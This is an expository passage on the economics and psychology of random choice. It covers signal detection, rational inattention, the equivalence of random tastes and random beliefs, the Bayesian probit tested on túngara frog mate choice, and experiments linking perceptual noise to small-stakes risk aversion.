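The theory assumes that each sound produces a normally distributed inner response. The tone raises its mean by d, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The listener reports a tone when the response exceeds a threshold. If a share p of trials contain the tone and she wants to be right as often as possible, Bayes' rule puts the threshold at

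c = d/2 + (1/d) · ln((1 − p)/p)

where c is measured from the average response to static alone. Take d = 0.85, the value for this listener. When half the trials contain a tone, the ideal threshold is 0.43, which gives 66% hits and 34% false alarms. When 70% do, it drops to −0.57, with 92% hits and 72% false alarms. The listener's hearing is no sharper in the second case. She needs less evidence to report something that she already had good reason to expect.

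The listener's results lay close to the best combinations of hits and false alarms achievable with d = 0.85, and they moved in the right direction when the tone became more or less common. This is good evidence that her answers depended on judgement as well as on the sound. It is weaker evidence that she followed Bayes' rule exactly, because a listener who moved her threshold only half as far as the rule requires would also produce one of these combinations.

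The experimenters produced a similar shift by keeping the tone at 50% of trials and changing the rewards for the two kinds of correct answer. The listener reported a tone more often when correctly reporting one earned a larger reward, although she had no new reason to believe that a tone was present. A bias towards one answer can therefore come from people's expectations or from the rewards, and we cannot tell which from the answers alone.

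### Paying for information

So far the amount of noise has been fixed, but people can often reduce it, as when a shopper reads more reviews or an employer extends an interview. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a chooser who decides what to find out and how much. Learning lowers her utility in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty on average, as measured by entropy. The utility she loses is therefore roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask. She can ask about anything, so she learns only what improves her choice enough to make up for that loss.

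Her best strategy leads to a version of the Bradley-Terry model. For two options,

log-odds of A over B = (γA − γB)/κ + ln(πA/πB)

Here κ is the value she gives up for each unit of information, and πA and πB are her probabilities of choosing each option, averaged over her prior. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model, with values measured in units of κ. The second depends only on κ and her prior, not on the options' actual values. If swapping the two options would leave her prior unchanged, πA equals πB and the second term is zero. Her choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no need to assume Gumbel noise.

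An example simplified from Matějka and McKay shows how much the second term can matter. A commuter knows the train is worth ½ to her. The bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and she can put effort into finding out more. Let κ be 0.455, so an advantage of ½ multiplies the odds by three.

| Prior chance that the bus is fast | Takes the bus when it is fast | Takes the bus when it is slow |
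|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 88% | 44% |
| 70% | 96% | 75% |
| 75% or more | 100% | 100% |

When the prior chance is 70%, she takes the bus on three out of four days when it is slow, even though the train would be better. At 75% and above, gathering information is not worth the effort, so she always takes the bus. An analyst who fitted the plain Bradley-Terry model to her choices on slow-bus days would wrongly conclude that she prefers the slow bus to the train.

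Choosing what to learn also rules out some strange results that fixed signals allow. Matějka and McKay give an example with two equally likely states of the world. Option 1 is worth −2 in the first state and 4 in the second. Option 2 is worth 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The chooser gets a reading of option 2's value that is off by less than 1 in either direction. This reveals the state, so she picks option 2 in the first state and option 1 in the second. If option 2 improves so that it is worth 0 in both states, the reading no longer gives her any information about the state, and she always picks option 1 because its average value is 1. Improving option 2 has reduced its share from 50% to zero. When the chooser can acquire any information she likes, subject to the entropy penalty, an improvement in her prior beliefs about an option never makes her less likely to choose it.

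The logistic shape depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any one prior, a rationally inattentive chooser can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model, given a suitable cost of information. A good logistic fit is therefore no evidence that people ration their attention. Changing what people expect and checking whether their choices shift as the theory predicts would be a better test. With more than two options, choices based on beliefs can also violate regularity, which no random utility model allows.

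### Is the chooser really Bayesian?

The derivation of Thurstone's formula requires only that the chooser has the same prior for both options, receives equally noisy signals about them, and picks the option with the higher posterior mean. She doesn't have to know the correct prior or the amount of noise, because any positive w leads to the same choice. Someone who takes every signal at face value, which amounts to setting w at 1, makes the same choices as a perfect Bayesian, so we cannot distinguish the two from choices between options like these.

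The assumption of equal noise can hold even when people make larger errors about larger quantities. In a 1984 study by Krueger that Woodford discusses, people judged which of two sheets of paper had more Xs typed on it. To be right 75% of the time, they needed a difference of about 3 Xs when one sheet had 25, about 12 when it had 100, and about 32 when it had 400. The noise therefore grows with the number of Xs. But if people perceive numbers on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale, the noise can be constant on that scale. Both numbers are compressed in the same way, so the sheet that seems to have more Xs is still the better guess.

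A chooser knows more about a familiar product than a new one, so her attitude to risk also matters when she compares them. In the example where A was harder to see, her remaining uncertainty about A has a variance of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for B. If she dislikes uncertainty, she will pick A even less often than 34% of the time.

The two worked cases do separate a Bayesian from other kinds of perceiver.

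| How she forms her belief | A has the better reputation, equal value | A is better but harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | picks A 76% | picks A 34% |
| Takes signals at face value | 50% | 71% |
| Mixes in her prior, but always with w = 0.8 | 57% | 71% |
| Mixes in her prior, but always with w = 0.3 | 95% | 71% |

Someone who uses her expectations without adjusting for how well she can see each option will still be swayed by reputation. But she won't turn against an option because it is harder to see. That happens only if she gives the noisier signal less weight, since equal weights preserve the order of the signals.

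To use this table, an analyst has to know the true values, the noise and what the chooser expected, none of which can be worked out from choice frequencies alone. For example, a shopper who always sets w at 0.8 and expects A to be four units better also picks A 76% of the time, and so does a shopper who gives A a flat bonus out of habit.

Experiments on perception are more informative because the experimenter knows the true value of what the person perceives. In 1909 Hollingworth had a person reproduce arm movements of various lengths. Woodford shows the results for sessions with movements of 10–70 mm, 30–150 mm and 70–250 mm. In each session, the person made the short movements too long and the long ones too short. The person made a 70 mm movement too short when it was the longest in the session, and too long when it was the shortest. Shrinkage predicts this if the person learns a new prior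 for each session.

A simple habit could also shrink the person's estimates towards the middle of the session's range. He might let each movement drift towards the last few he had made, without calculating how reliable his memory was. But a fixed habit would shrink every estimate by the same proportion, while a Bayesian would shrink the less reliable ones more. Some perceptual evidence fits the Bayesian account on this point. Woodford cites a finding that people misjudge the speed of a moving image more when its contrast is low. Still, Woodford proposes optimal inference as a benchmark, which is a weaker claim than saying people carry it out exactly.

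An analyst can't directly measure the true value of a coffee or a job candidate, and if she can choose any prior, she can explain almost any split in people's choices between two options. She can test the Bayesian account only if she measures what people expected beforehand or changes how well they can perceive the options.

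## What choice frequencies can and cannot reveal

An analyst who sees only how often people choose each option cannot tell whether people's tastes vary or their beliefs do. Strzalecki states in his textbook that when the number of options is finite, random tastes and random beliefs can produce exactly the same set of average choice frequencies. The result covers every menu formed from those options.

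### One population, two descriptions

In a random-belief model, everyone has the same utility function, but an option's utility depends on a *state*, which can be any relevant fact the chooser may not know. She starts with a prior over the states, receives a signal, and picks the option with the highest expected utility given that signal. The analyst counts choices across all states and signals, so the theorem concerns average frequencies. The theorem also assumes that her signals do not depend on the menu.

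Suppose that beliefs caused the split among the hundred people, of whom 76 chose A and 24 chose B. Each person's signal gave her an expected utility for A and another for B, and for 76 of them the one for A was higher. If we relabel these expected utilities as utilities, we get a population in which 76 people prefer A and 24 prefer B. The same relabeling works with more options. Each signal produces a list of expected utilities, and so a ranking, and the share of signals that produce a given ranking becomes the share of people who have it.

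For the other direction, suppose that 76 people prefer A, a latte, and 24 prefer B, a black coffee. We can redescribe all 100 as sharing one utility function, which ranks a latte higher for anyone who digests milk well and a black coffee higher for anyone who doesn't. The state is whether a person digests milk well. The prior probability that she does is 76%, and each person learns her own state before ordering. The same 76 people order lattes. There is often no clear line between a taste and a fact about oneself, so this redescription need not be a trick of wording.

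Nobody in the second description makes a mistake, but 76% of people could also order lattes if some did. Suppose lattes suit 82.5% of people, and each person's sense of which drink suits her is right 90% of the time. Then 74.25% of people correctly order a latte and another 1.75% order one by mistake, which again makes 76%. Ten percent of people get the drink that suits them less, although each chose sensibly given what she knew. So the 76% figure is compatible with no mistakes, a 10% mistake rate, and many other rates.

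Mistakes raise the same difficulty. Ke (2018) observes that people seem to make identical choices whether the random term in their utility is a taste shock or a mistake.

### Probability times utility

The theorem holds because choices depend on probability multiplied by utility, and their product does not determine either factor. Suppose Ann and Beth are packing for a day out. Ann thinks rain is likely, while Beth thinks it is less likely but hates getting wet.

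| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Utility of an umbrella if it rains | 10 | 20 |
| Utility of sunglasses if it stays dry | 7 | 4 |
| Expected utility of the umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of the sunglasses | 2.8 | 2.8 |

This example assumes that an umbrella is worth nothing in dry weather and sunglasses are worth nothing in the rain. If Beth values every other item they could pack twice as much as Ann does in the rain and 4/7 as much in dry weather, the two women will make the same choices from every menu, but for different reasons.

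Now suppose one woman's forecast changes from morning to morning. When her probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.6, her choices change exactly as if her forecast had stayed at 0.3 while her rainy-day utilities doubled and her dry-day utilities shrank to 4/7 of their previous values. An analyst who sees only what she packs can't tell whether her beliefs or her tastes have changed. This is possible because her utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the same umbrella is worth a different amount to her depending on whether it rains.

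Block and Marschak (1960), quoted in Caplin's *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016), warned that a man who sometimes chooses one object and sometimes another may have trouble perceiving their characteristics. Or he may know them exactly, find the two objects almost equally desirable, and vacillate. They called these causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and thought separating them could matter for predicting what people will do if only one of them changes. For example, a clearer label should make choices more consistent for a man who can't read the old one, but not for a man who vacillates.

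They also admitted that the options in their own theory combined information and desirability in some unknown way. They still took choice probabilities as their basic data, because these were closest to what economists usually observe, but they discussed other possible kinds of data in a section of the paper. Caplin thinks that section had little lasting effect. His example of the problem is someone who picks an orange when an apple is also available. Her choice means something quite different if she never noticed the apple than if she considered it.

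### What pairs can refute

Choice frequencies can still show that random tastes and random beliefs are both wrong, at least in the form that the theorem covers. With choices from pairs alone, the simplest test needs three options:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

A person who ranks x, y and z can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in the formula, because agreeing with all three would mean ranking x above y, y above z and z above x. The sum on the left is the average number of agreements per person, so it cannot exceed two either. Frequencies of 0.8 for all three comparisons add up to 2.4, so no random utility model can produce them.

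Majorities can go in a circle even when every individual has consistent tastes. If a third of people rank the options x, y, z, another third y, z, x and the rest z, x, y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z and two-thirds prefer z to x. These frequencies add up to exactly 2, the most that consistent tastes allow. Circular majorities are therefore no sign that any individual is confused unless the three frequencies add up to more than 2. With up to five options, frequencies that stay within this limit for every trio, in both directions round the circle, always fit some random utility model. With six or more, they must also meet further conditions.

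All the tests of random utility follow the same recipe. List some choices, such as A from a menu of A, B and C, and B from a menu of A and B. Work out the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking could lead to. The frequencies of these choices cannot add up to more than that number. In this example the number is one, since nobody who ranks A first of three ranks B above A. So

P(A from A, B, C) + P(B from A, B) ≤ 1

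A's share of the larger menu cannot exceed its share of the smaller one, because the shares of A and B in the pair add up to one. This is *regularity*, the rule that adding an option never raises the chance of choosing one already there. McFadden and Marcel Richter showed in 1991 that frequencies that pass every test of this kind, including tests whose lists repeat a choice, fit some random utility model. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves this result in one short paragraph.

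These tests constrain pairwise data much less than Thurstone's Case V does. If x beats y 76% of the time and y beats z 76% of the time, Case V requires x to beat z 92% of the time. Random utility models in general allow anything from 52% to 100%. An analyst who rejects Case V therefore learns something about the shape of the noise but very little about its source.

### Changing the odds and recording the truth

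To separate tastes from beliefs, the analyst needs something besides choices from menus. One option is to change what people expect, as in the experiment with a tone in static. Suppose people pick the heavier of two bags of coffee. The left bag is heavier in 50% of trials in one batch and 80% in another, and people know this. The weight difference is the same in every trial. If the noise is normally distributed, a Bayesian who is right 76% of the time in the first batch should behave as follows.

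| | Odds even | Left bag heavier in 80% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Picks left when the left bag is heavier | 76% | 95% |
| Picks left when the right bag is heavier | 24% | 61% |

The rows compare identical pairs of bags, so a fixed distribution of tastes cannot explain the difference between the columns. An analyst could still fit a separate distribution of tastes to each batch, but would have to explain why people suddenly started liking the left bag. Such a change in taste is implausible for bags, though it would be quite reasonable for brands, because someone may enjoy a coffee more when she believes it comes from a famous roaster. The method works best when the information that changes people's expectations gives them no other reason to want the option.

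The table also requires a record of which bag was heavier in each trial. Caplin calls choice frequencies recorded separately for each true state "state-dependent stochastic choice data". He traces them to the psychologist Ernst Weber's work in 1834 and argues that economists should collect them far more often. If either bag is equally likely to be heavier, someone with perfect perception, someone who is right 76% of the time and someone who guesses all pick the left bag half the time overall. But when the left bag is heavier, they pick it 100%, 76% and 50% of the time, respectively.

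The analyst must also know that people want the heavier bag before calling the wrong answers mistakes. An experimenter can arrange this by paying for correct answers.

An analyst with a record of which bag was heavier in each trial can check the Bayesian account without knowing how noisy anyone's perception is. Suppose the left bag is heavier in 70 of 100 trials, and someone chooses correctly 60% of the time whichever bag is heavier. She picks the right bag 28 times when the left one is heavier and 18 times when the right one is. Most of her choices of the right bag are wrong, so she would do better to pick the left one every time. A Bayesian who knew the odds would do so, however poor her perception. If this person knows the odds and wants to choose correctly, she is not using her information well.

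Caplin mentions other data that could help, including surveys of people's beliefs, the time they take to decide, and the order in which they search the options.

### Bets with the same prize

An analyst who cannot control or record the state can still learn what people believe from well-chosen bets. Suppose Ann must choose between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if the next ball drawn from an urn is red. She knows the share of red balls. If £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, its value cancels from the comparison, and she takes the rain ticket whenever she thinks rain is more likely than a red ball. Changes in her mood or attitude to risk don't affect the choice, because both tickets have the same prize.

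The analyst can find the whole distribution of a chooser's beliefs by changing the share of red balls. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On half of all mornings, a well-informed chooser thinks the probability of rain is 80%, and on the other half she thinks it is 20%. An uninformed chooser always thinks it is 50%.

| Red balls in the urn | Takes the rain ticket, well informed | Takes the rain ticket, uninformed |
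|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the better-informed person's choices vary more. Jay Lu's *Random Choice and Private Information* (2016) develops this kind of inference for an analyst who never sees what the person learns. The analyst can use the dispersion of choices to measure how good the person's information is, and can also work out how much the person should value a menu before receiving that information. If the well-informed person can choose between a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain after hearing the forecast, she always has an 80% chance of winning. Having that choice is worth as much to her as an urn ticket with 80% red balls, while a rain ticket she must take before the forecast is worth only as much as an urn ticket with 50% red balls.

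Lu also gives tests of whether beliefs are well calibrated. If Ann's beliefs are well calibrated, it should rain on 80% of the mornings when she bets as though the probability of rain were 80%. The analyst needs a record of the weather to check this.

The inference goes wrong if the prize is worth more in one state than in another. Suppose the prize is an umbrella that will be worth 2 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, and Ann thinks rain has a probability of one half. The rain ticket is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her. An umbrella she receives whether or not it rains is worth 1.5 on average, so she will value the two tickets equally when two-thirds of the balls in the urn are red. The analyst would conclude that she thinks rain has a probability of two-thirds. The assumption that the prize is worth the same in every state is much safer for small sums of money than for umbrellas, but choices alone do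 not establish it. A dislike of betting on unknown odds would also distort the result, because people who have it would favour the urn.

### Deciding tonight about tomorrow

Another kind of evidence comes from choices that fix which options will be available later. Suppose a woman decides tonight whether to have breakfast tomorrow at a café that serves only coffee or at one that serves coffee and tea. An analyst knows that she would pick coffee on 75% of mornings if both drinks were available. The table shows four possible reasons for this, with the average utility she can expect from each café.

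| Why her choice varies | Utility of coffee | Utility of tea | Coffee-only café | Café with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes change | 4 on three mornings in four, otherwise 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| She learns each morning how good the coffee is | 4 on three mornings in four, otherwise 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| She likes both equally and breaks the tie at random | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| She slips on one morning in four | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |

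If her tastes change, she should be willing to give up something for the larger menu, because she will want tea on some mornings. If she only breaks ties at random, the larger menu is worth no more to her than the smaller one. If she sometimes orders the wrong drink by mistake and knows it, she should prefer the café where she can't.

The first two rows are identical, so we can't tell from her taste for flexibility whether she expects to want something different or to learn something new. A predictable change would distinguish the two, because tastes can change on schedule, as when she knows tonight that she will want coffee at eight and tea at four. If she is only learning, she can't expect to think better of the coffee tomorrow, on average, than she does today, because she should then already think better of it. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study which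 patterns of choice over time are consistent with utilities that vary at random.

In practice, this evidence is more ambiguous than it looks in the table. A person may not foresee her own slips. She may also avoid the larger menu because tea tempts her, or choose it because she likes having a choice.

### When a third option brings information

The theorem assumes that the chooser's signals stay the same whichever options are on the menu. Often they don't. Someone who sees a third flat learns something about what flats in that area are like, and so about the first two. Paulo Natenzon built a model of this kind, which he calls the Bayesian probit. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, presents it as a way to recover stable preferences from choices that change with the menu. He had explained it step by step in a 2016 talk, *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*

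Each option i has a fixed utility μi. The chooser doesn't know it, and her prior is that the utilities are independent draws from one normal distribution. We can set its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, because other values only change the units. For every option on the menu, she receives a signal

Xi = μi + εi

The errors εi are normal with mean zero and variance 1/t, so t measures how precise her information is. The errors for options i and j have correlation rij between 0 and 1. She chooses the option with the highest posterior mean given *all* the signals from the menu.

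The correlation represents how similar two options are. Natenzon takes this idea from experiments on perception, in which people compare the areas of two triangles or the number of points on two stars. They make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, as in Thurstone's model, but also when the objects are more alike in other ways. For example, it is easier to see which of two triangles is larger if they have the same shape. In the model, highly correlated errors push both signals up or down together and mostly cancel when the chooser compares the signals, as when someone weighs two parcels on the same faulty scale.

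With two options, the prior cancels, as it did when the errors were independent. The chooser picks the option with the higher signal, so

P(i over j) = Φ( √t · (μi − μj) / √(2(1 − rij)) )

Natenzon's model gives the same pairwise choice probabilities as Thurstone's complete law of 1927 with equal dispersions. An analyst who sees only pairwise choices therefore cannot distinguish Natenzon's Bayesian decision maker from a population whose tastes are normally distributed with the same correlations.

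The formula requires less consistency than Case V does. If i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i must beat k by more than the smaller of those two majorities, but not necessarily the larger. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) characterises a broader family of pairwise models in which some options are easier to compare than others. This family overlaps with random utility, but neither contains the other.

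Adding a third option can change the choice between the first two because its signal affects the chooser's beliefs about them. In an extreme case, she can tell nothing about how A compares with B, so she picks each half the time. Then C appears, and it is so similar to A that she can see with certainty that A is better than C. Six rankings of the three options were equally likely at the start, and three remain: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. A comes first in two of them and B in one. If the options' values are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better of two draws averages 0.56, so she now expects 0.56 from A and still expects 0 from B. She therefore picks A every time. Adding the inferior option C has raised A's share from 50% to 100%.

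She still maximises a fixed utility, so the violation of regularity comes from her information. If she could see C even when she could not choose it, she would have the same beliefs with either menu. Making C available then could not make her choose A or B more often, as the theorem requires.

### The túngara frogs

Natenzon tests his model on frogs. Female túngara frogs choose a mate by his call, and hop towards a loudspeaker that plays a call they like. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2015, Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan simulated three males. B called once a second, A once every two seconds and C once every four. The researchers played the more attractive calls at slower rates. In a further test, females could hear C but not choose it.

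The table gives the frogs' choices and the fit of two models, from Natenzon's talk.

| Calls | Choice | Frogs | Bayesian probit | Best random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 37% | 37% | 48% |
| B and C | B | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| A and C | A | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| A, B and C | A | 55% | 57% | 48% |
| | B | 28% | 26% | 35% |
| | C | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| A and B, with C audible but unavailable | A | 61% | 60% | 48% |

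Given that B beat A 63% of the time and A beat C 84% of the time, Case V predicts that B would beat C 91% of the time, but B won only 69%. Some other random utility model fits all three pairs exactly, because the frequencies of B over A, A over C and C over B add up to 1.78, which is within the limit of 2.

No random utility model fits the choices from both the pair and the trio. A's share rose from 37% to 55% when C joined A and B. The frequencies of choosing B from the pair and A from the trio therefore add up to 1.18, but regularity allows at most 1. Differences in taste among the females cannot explain this. The best-fitting random utility model gives A 48% both with and without C.

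Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs choose irrationally, but Natenzon thinks they may be making good use of poor information. He estimates the utilities at about 1.96 for B, 0.45 for A and −0.57 for C, measured in standard deviations of the frogs' prior. This would make B better than 97.5% of males. The females' information is very imprecise, with t at 0.075, but the correlation for A and C is 0.95, so they can compare those two fairly well. With these estimates, a female who hears only A and B believes, on average, that A is worth 0.01 and B 0.13. When she also hears C, her average belief about A rises to 0.24, because A compares favorably with C, and her average belief about B falls to 0.10. On average over all trios of males, hearing a third call would help her choose, but it misleads her here because B is unusually good and hard to compare with the others.

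The most informative test is the one in which females could hear C but not choose it. When they could also choose C, A's share fell from 61% to 55% and B's from 39% to 28%, so regularity holds when the calls they hear are the same. The violation of regularity comes from hearing C, as an account based on information predicts, although hearing C might also change what a female wants.

The numerical fit is less impressive than it looks, because Natenzon's model, the Bayesian probit, has seven free parameters and the experiment supplies only six independent frequencies. Natenzon reports that the data are about 360 times as likely under his model as under any random utility model, and that his model still scores better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. He also fitted the models without the last test and then predicted it. The Bayesian probit predicted exactly the observed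 61% for A, while the random utility model predicted 42%. A much cruder rule, which takes the choices from all three calls and drops those for C, also does reasonably well, predicting 66% for A.

Adding an option can also increase how often other species choose an existing one. Natenzon cites studies of people, macaques, jays, honeybees and slime mould, which has no brain to perform Bayesian calculations. He suggests that evolution could favour any simple rule whose results resemble those of Bayesian updating.

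Deliberate randomisation can also explain such violations. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019) shows that randomising on purpose as a hedge necessarily violates regularity. Suppose a woman is unsure of her own tastes and judges each plan by its worst case. Holiday A will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0 to her, C will be worth 0 if A is worth 10 and 10 if A is worth 0, and B is worth 4 for certain. Between A and B, she chooses B. When C is available, she prefers a coin flip between A and C, because it gives her an average of 5 whatever her tastes turn out to be. Adding C therefore raises A's share from zero to 50% without changing how well she perceives the options.

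## Experiments that change how clearly people see the options

An experimenter can keep the options the same and change how clearly people perceive them, for example by giving people less time or by hiding one option before they choose. This can separate early noise from late noise. Late noise affects only the comparison of the options, so adding more of it makes a person's choices more random but doesn't move her indifference point, the offer she accepts half the time. A Bayesian with early noise relies more on her prior when she perceives the options less clearly, so her indifference point can move as well.

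Suppose she can have $10 for certain or a gamble that pays $20 with probability 0.58 and otherwise nothing. As in the account of Mosteller and Nogee's gambler, she perceives sums of money on a logarithmic scale, with noise ν and a prior of standard deviation σ. If C is the sure sum, X the prize and p the chance of winning it, then

P(gamble) = Φ( [ln(X/C) − (1 + ν²/σ²)·ln(1/p)] / (ν√2) )

The noise appears in the denominator, where it makes her choices more random, and in the numerator, where it raises the prize she needs. Late noise would affect only the denominator. In the table, σ is 0.35 and both kinds of chooser start at the same point.

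| Noise, ν | Takes the gamble, late noise | Takes the gamble, early noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 28% |

Early noise can turn a majority for the gamble into a majority against it, but late noise can only pull a majority towards 50%, not past it.

The test works only if shrinkage affects the two options differently, which it doesn't when someone judges which of two parcels is heavier. A shift also doesn't strictly rule out changing tastes, since a person in a hurry might really want to take fewer risks. But a theory of tastes doesn't predict the direction of the shift.

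### Why wealth can't explain a refusal to bet 5 cents

Mosteller and Nogee assumed that the offers people accepted half the time traced their utility curves. The man accepted a 5-cent bet half the time only when he could win about 10.7 cents. On this view, he was cautious because each extra cent of wealth was worth a little less to him. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 why this kind of explanation fails for small bets.

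The man would usually have turned down an offer of 10.5 cents, which is a bet between gaining 5.5 cents and losing 5. The 5.5 cents he could gain must therefore have been worth less to him than the 5 he could lose. For this to be true, a cent must be worth at least one-eleventh less to him at the top of that 10.5-cent range than at the bottom. If he would refuse the same bet at any level of wealth, the value of a cent keeps falling by at least one-eleventh with every 10.5 cents he gains. The most that any fortune could be worth to him, with each cent valued as he values one today, is

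10.5 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 10.5 × 11 = 115.5 cents

The same reasoning in the other direction implies that losing a dollar is at least as bad as losing 155 cents at today's value. So he would refuse a bet with an even chance of winning any sum, however large, or losing a dollar, and nobody believes he would do that.

This rules out a fixed utility of total wealth, with or without late noise. People could still be applying a utility to each gain or loss separately, as in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice.

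### People who choose more randomly also look more cautious

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, tested the early-noise account on 20 Columbia University students. Each student made several hundred choices between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize between one and four times as large. The experimenters used awkward figures so that students would judge sizes quickly instead of calculating exactly, as they could with half of $20. They repeated each choice several times in random order, so that students would judge it afresh.

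The formula above contains only the ratio of the prize to the sure sum, so someone who accepts a chance at $20 over a sure $10 in 60% of trials should accept the same chance at $40 over a sure $20 just as often. Khaw and colleagues found that this was roughly true. When they plotted acceptance against the ratio, the curves for the six sure sums nearly coincided, although the curve for $31.40 was flatter. For 19 of the 20 students, a model with one curve for all six sums did better than a model with six separate curves, after a penalty for extra parameters. The pattern may not hold for larger sums. In a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more cautious as real stakes rose into the hundreds of dollars.

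The early-noise model also fitted much better than models that add noise to the expected utility of each gamble. In the closest comparison, the data favoured it by a factor of more than 10²⁶. But this doesn't show where the noise enters. Suppose a student perceives sums of money accurately, values a gain of X at X^β with β below 1, and makes late errors proportional to the values she compares. Her choices would follow exactly the early-noise model's formula, with β equal to 1/(1 + ν²/σ²). The comparison rejects only late noise of a fixed size, which was already hard to reconcile with the choices of very cautious people.

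Differences between students are better evidence. Under the early-noise model, the students who choose most erratically should also look the most cautious. There is no reason to expect this if caution is a taste and the noise comes late. Khaw and colleagues found a strong correlation in the predicted direction among the 19 students whose choices fitted a single curve.

Carelessness could produce the same correlation. If a student takes the sure sum without reading the offer on three trials in ten, her acceptance rate will reach 50% only at an offer that she would accept 71% of the time when paying attention. She will look both noisier and more cautious, even without shrinkage.

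The effect of wording is also evidence against late noise alone. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine receiving a gift and then making a choice. In the first version, people received 1,000 Israeli pounds and chose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the second, they received 2,000 and chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both versions offer the same final sums: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. If people valued the final sums correctly and only then made errors, the wording wouldn't matter. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people estimate each amount separately before combining them. Shrinkage makes the larger amount look smaller than it is, which makes a gamble on gains less attractive and a gamble on losses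 more attractive. Prospect theory predicts the same reversal by assuming that people care about gains and losses as such, so the reversal isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Judging coins and judging gambles

One way to deal with careless students is to measure their perception in a task without gambling. In *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*, Barretto-García and colleagues (2023) showed 64 people pairs of coin clouds and asked which cloud contained more coins. The same people then chose between sure sums and gambles with a 55% chance of winning. The amounts appeared as coins in some trials and as numerals in others.

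A person who maximises her average winnings should take such a gamble when the prize is more than 1/0.55, or 1.82, times the sure sum. These people needed a prize of about 2.2 times the sure sum when the amounts were shown as numerals, and about 2.5 times when they were shown as coins. The amounts were the same in both formats, so making them harder to read made people more cautious, as the early-noise account predicts.

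People who were better at comparing coin clouds were also less cautious about gambles. The correlation was about 0.35 when the gambles used coins and 0.28 when they used numerals. A taste for safety can't easily explain this, because comparing coin clouds involved no risk. But these correlations account for only about 12% and 8% of the variation in caution between people. Some of the rest is measurement error, and some could well be taste. General attentiveness could also help a person with both tasks.

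Interfering with perception directly would avoid that last problem. The study *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations* used magnetic stimulation to disturb a part of the brain that responds to numbers. People's choices became noisier, as expected, but they also became more willing to take risks. In the fitted model, this happens because small amounts are perceived with more noise, which makes them seem larger. That could be a form of shrinkage, but the simple version of the theory, with equal noise for every amount, predicts more caution. A theory that lets noise affect only some amounts can explain a shift in either direction after the fact, so testing it requires experiments in which the experimenter controls which amounts are affected.

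### One option on the screen and one in memory

de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations*, ran an experiment of this kind. Thirty people chose between a sure 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger prize. They saw the two amounts as clouds of coins, one after the other, and had to hold the first in memory while they looked at the second. Memory should make the first amount noisier, whichever option it belongs to.

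The prediction is unusual because it depends on both the order and the size of the stakes. Suppose a person expects amounts of around 14 francs. On a logarithmic scale, she puts a weight of 0.6 on an amount she remembers and 0.9 on one she can see, with the rest on her prior. The table shows what she thinks each option is worth for two gambles that are exactly fair. (The weights are made up for illustration.)

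| Offer, in francs | Prize shown first | Sure sum shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain, or a 55% chance of 9.1 | gamble 5.9, sure sum 5.5 | gamble 5.2, sure sum 7.5 |
| 28 for certain, or a 55% chance of 50.9 | gamble 16.7, sure sum 26.1 | gamble 24.6, sure sum 21.2 |

She remembers small amounts as larger than they were and large amounts as smaller. Showing her the prize first therefore makes the small gamble more attractive and the large one less attractive.

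The participants' choices shifted in these directions. When the prize came first, people facing the lowest stakes behaved on average as if they needed a prize only 1.72 times the sure sum to accept the gamble, slightly less than a fair gamble offers. At the highest stakes they needed 2.68 times. The estimate for the lowest stakes is uncertain enough that people may have been mildly cautious there, but the two orders differed at every stake size. Late noise alone can't produce this pattern. A fixed taste for risk can't either, because the same person faced the same pair of options in both orders.

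de Hollander and colleagues repeated the experiment with 58 people and ordinary numerals. Showing the prize first made these people more cautious, especially at high stakes, but they did not become bolder at low stakes. Only 10 of the 58 clearly perceived the first amount less precisely than the second, and 5 clearly showed the opposite. So the effect of order survives with written numbers, but memory noise is a less convincing explanation of it there. Perhaps some people attended more closely to the first number.

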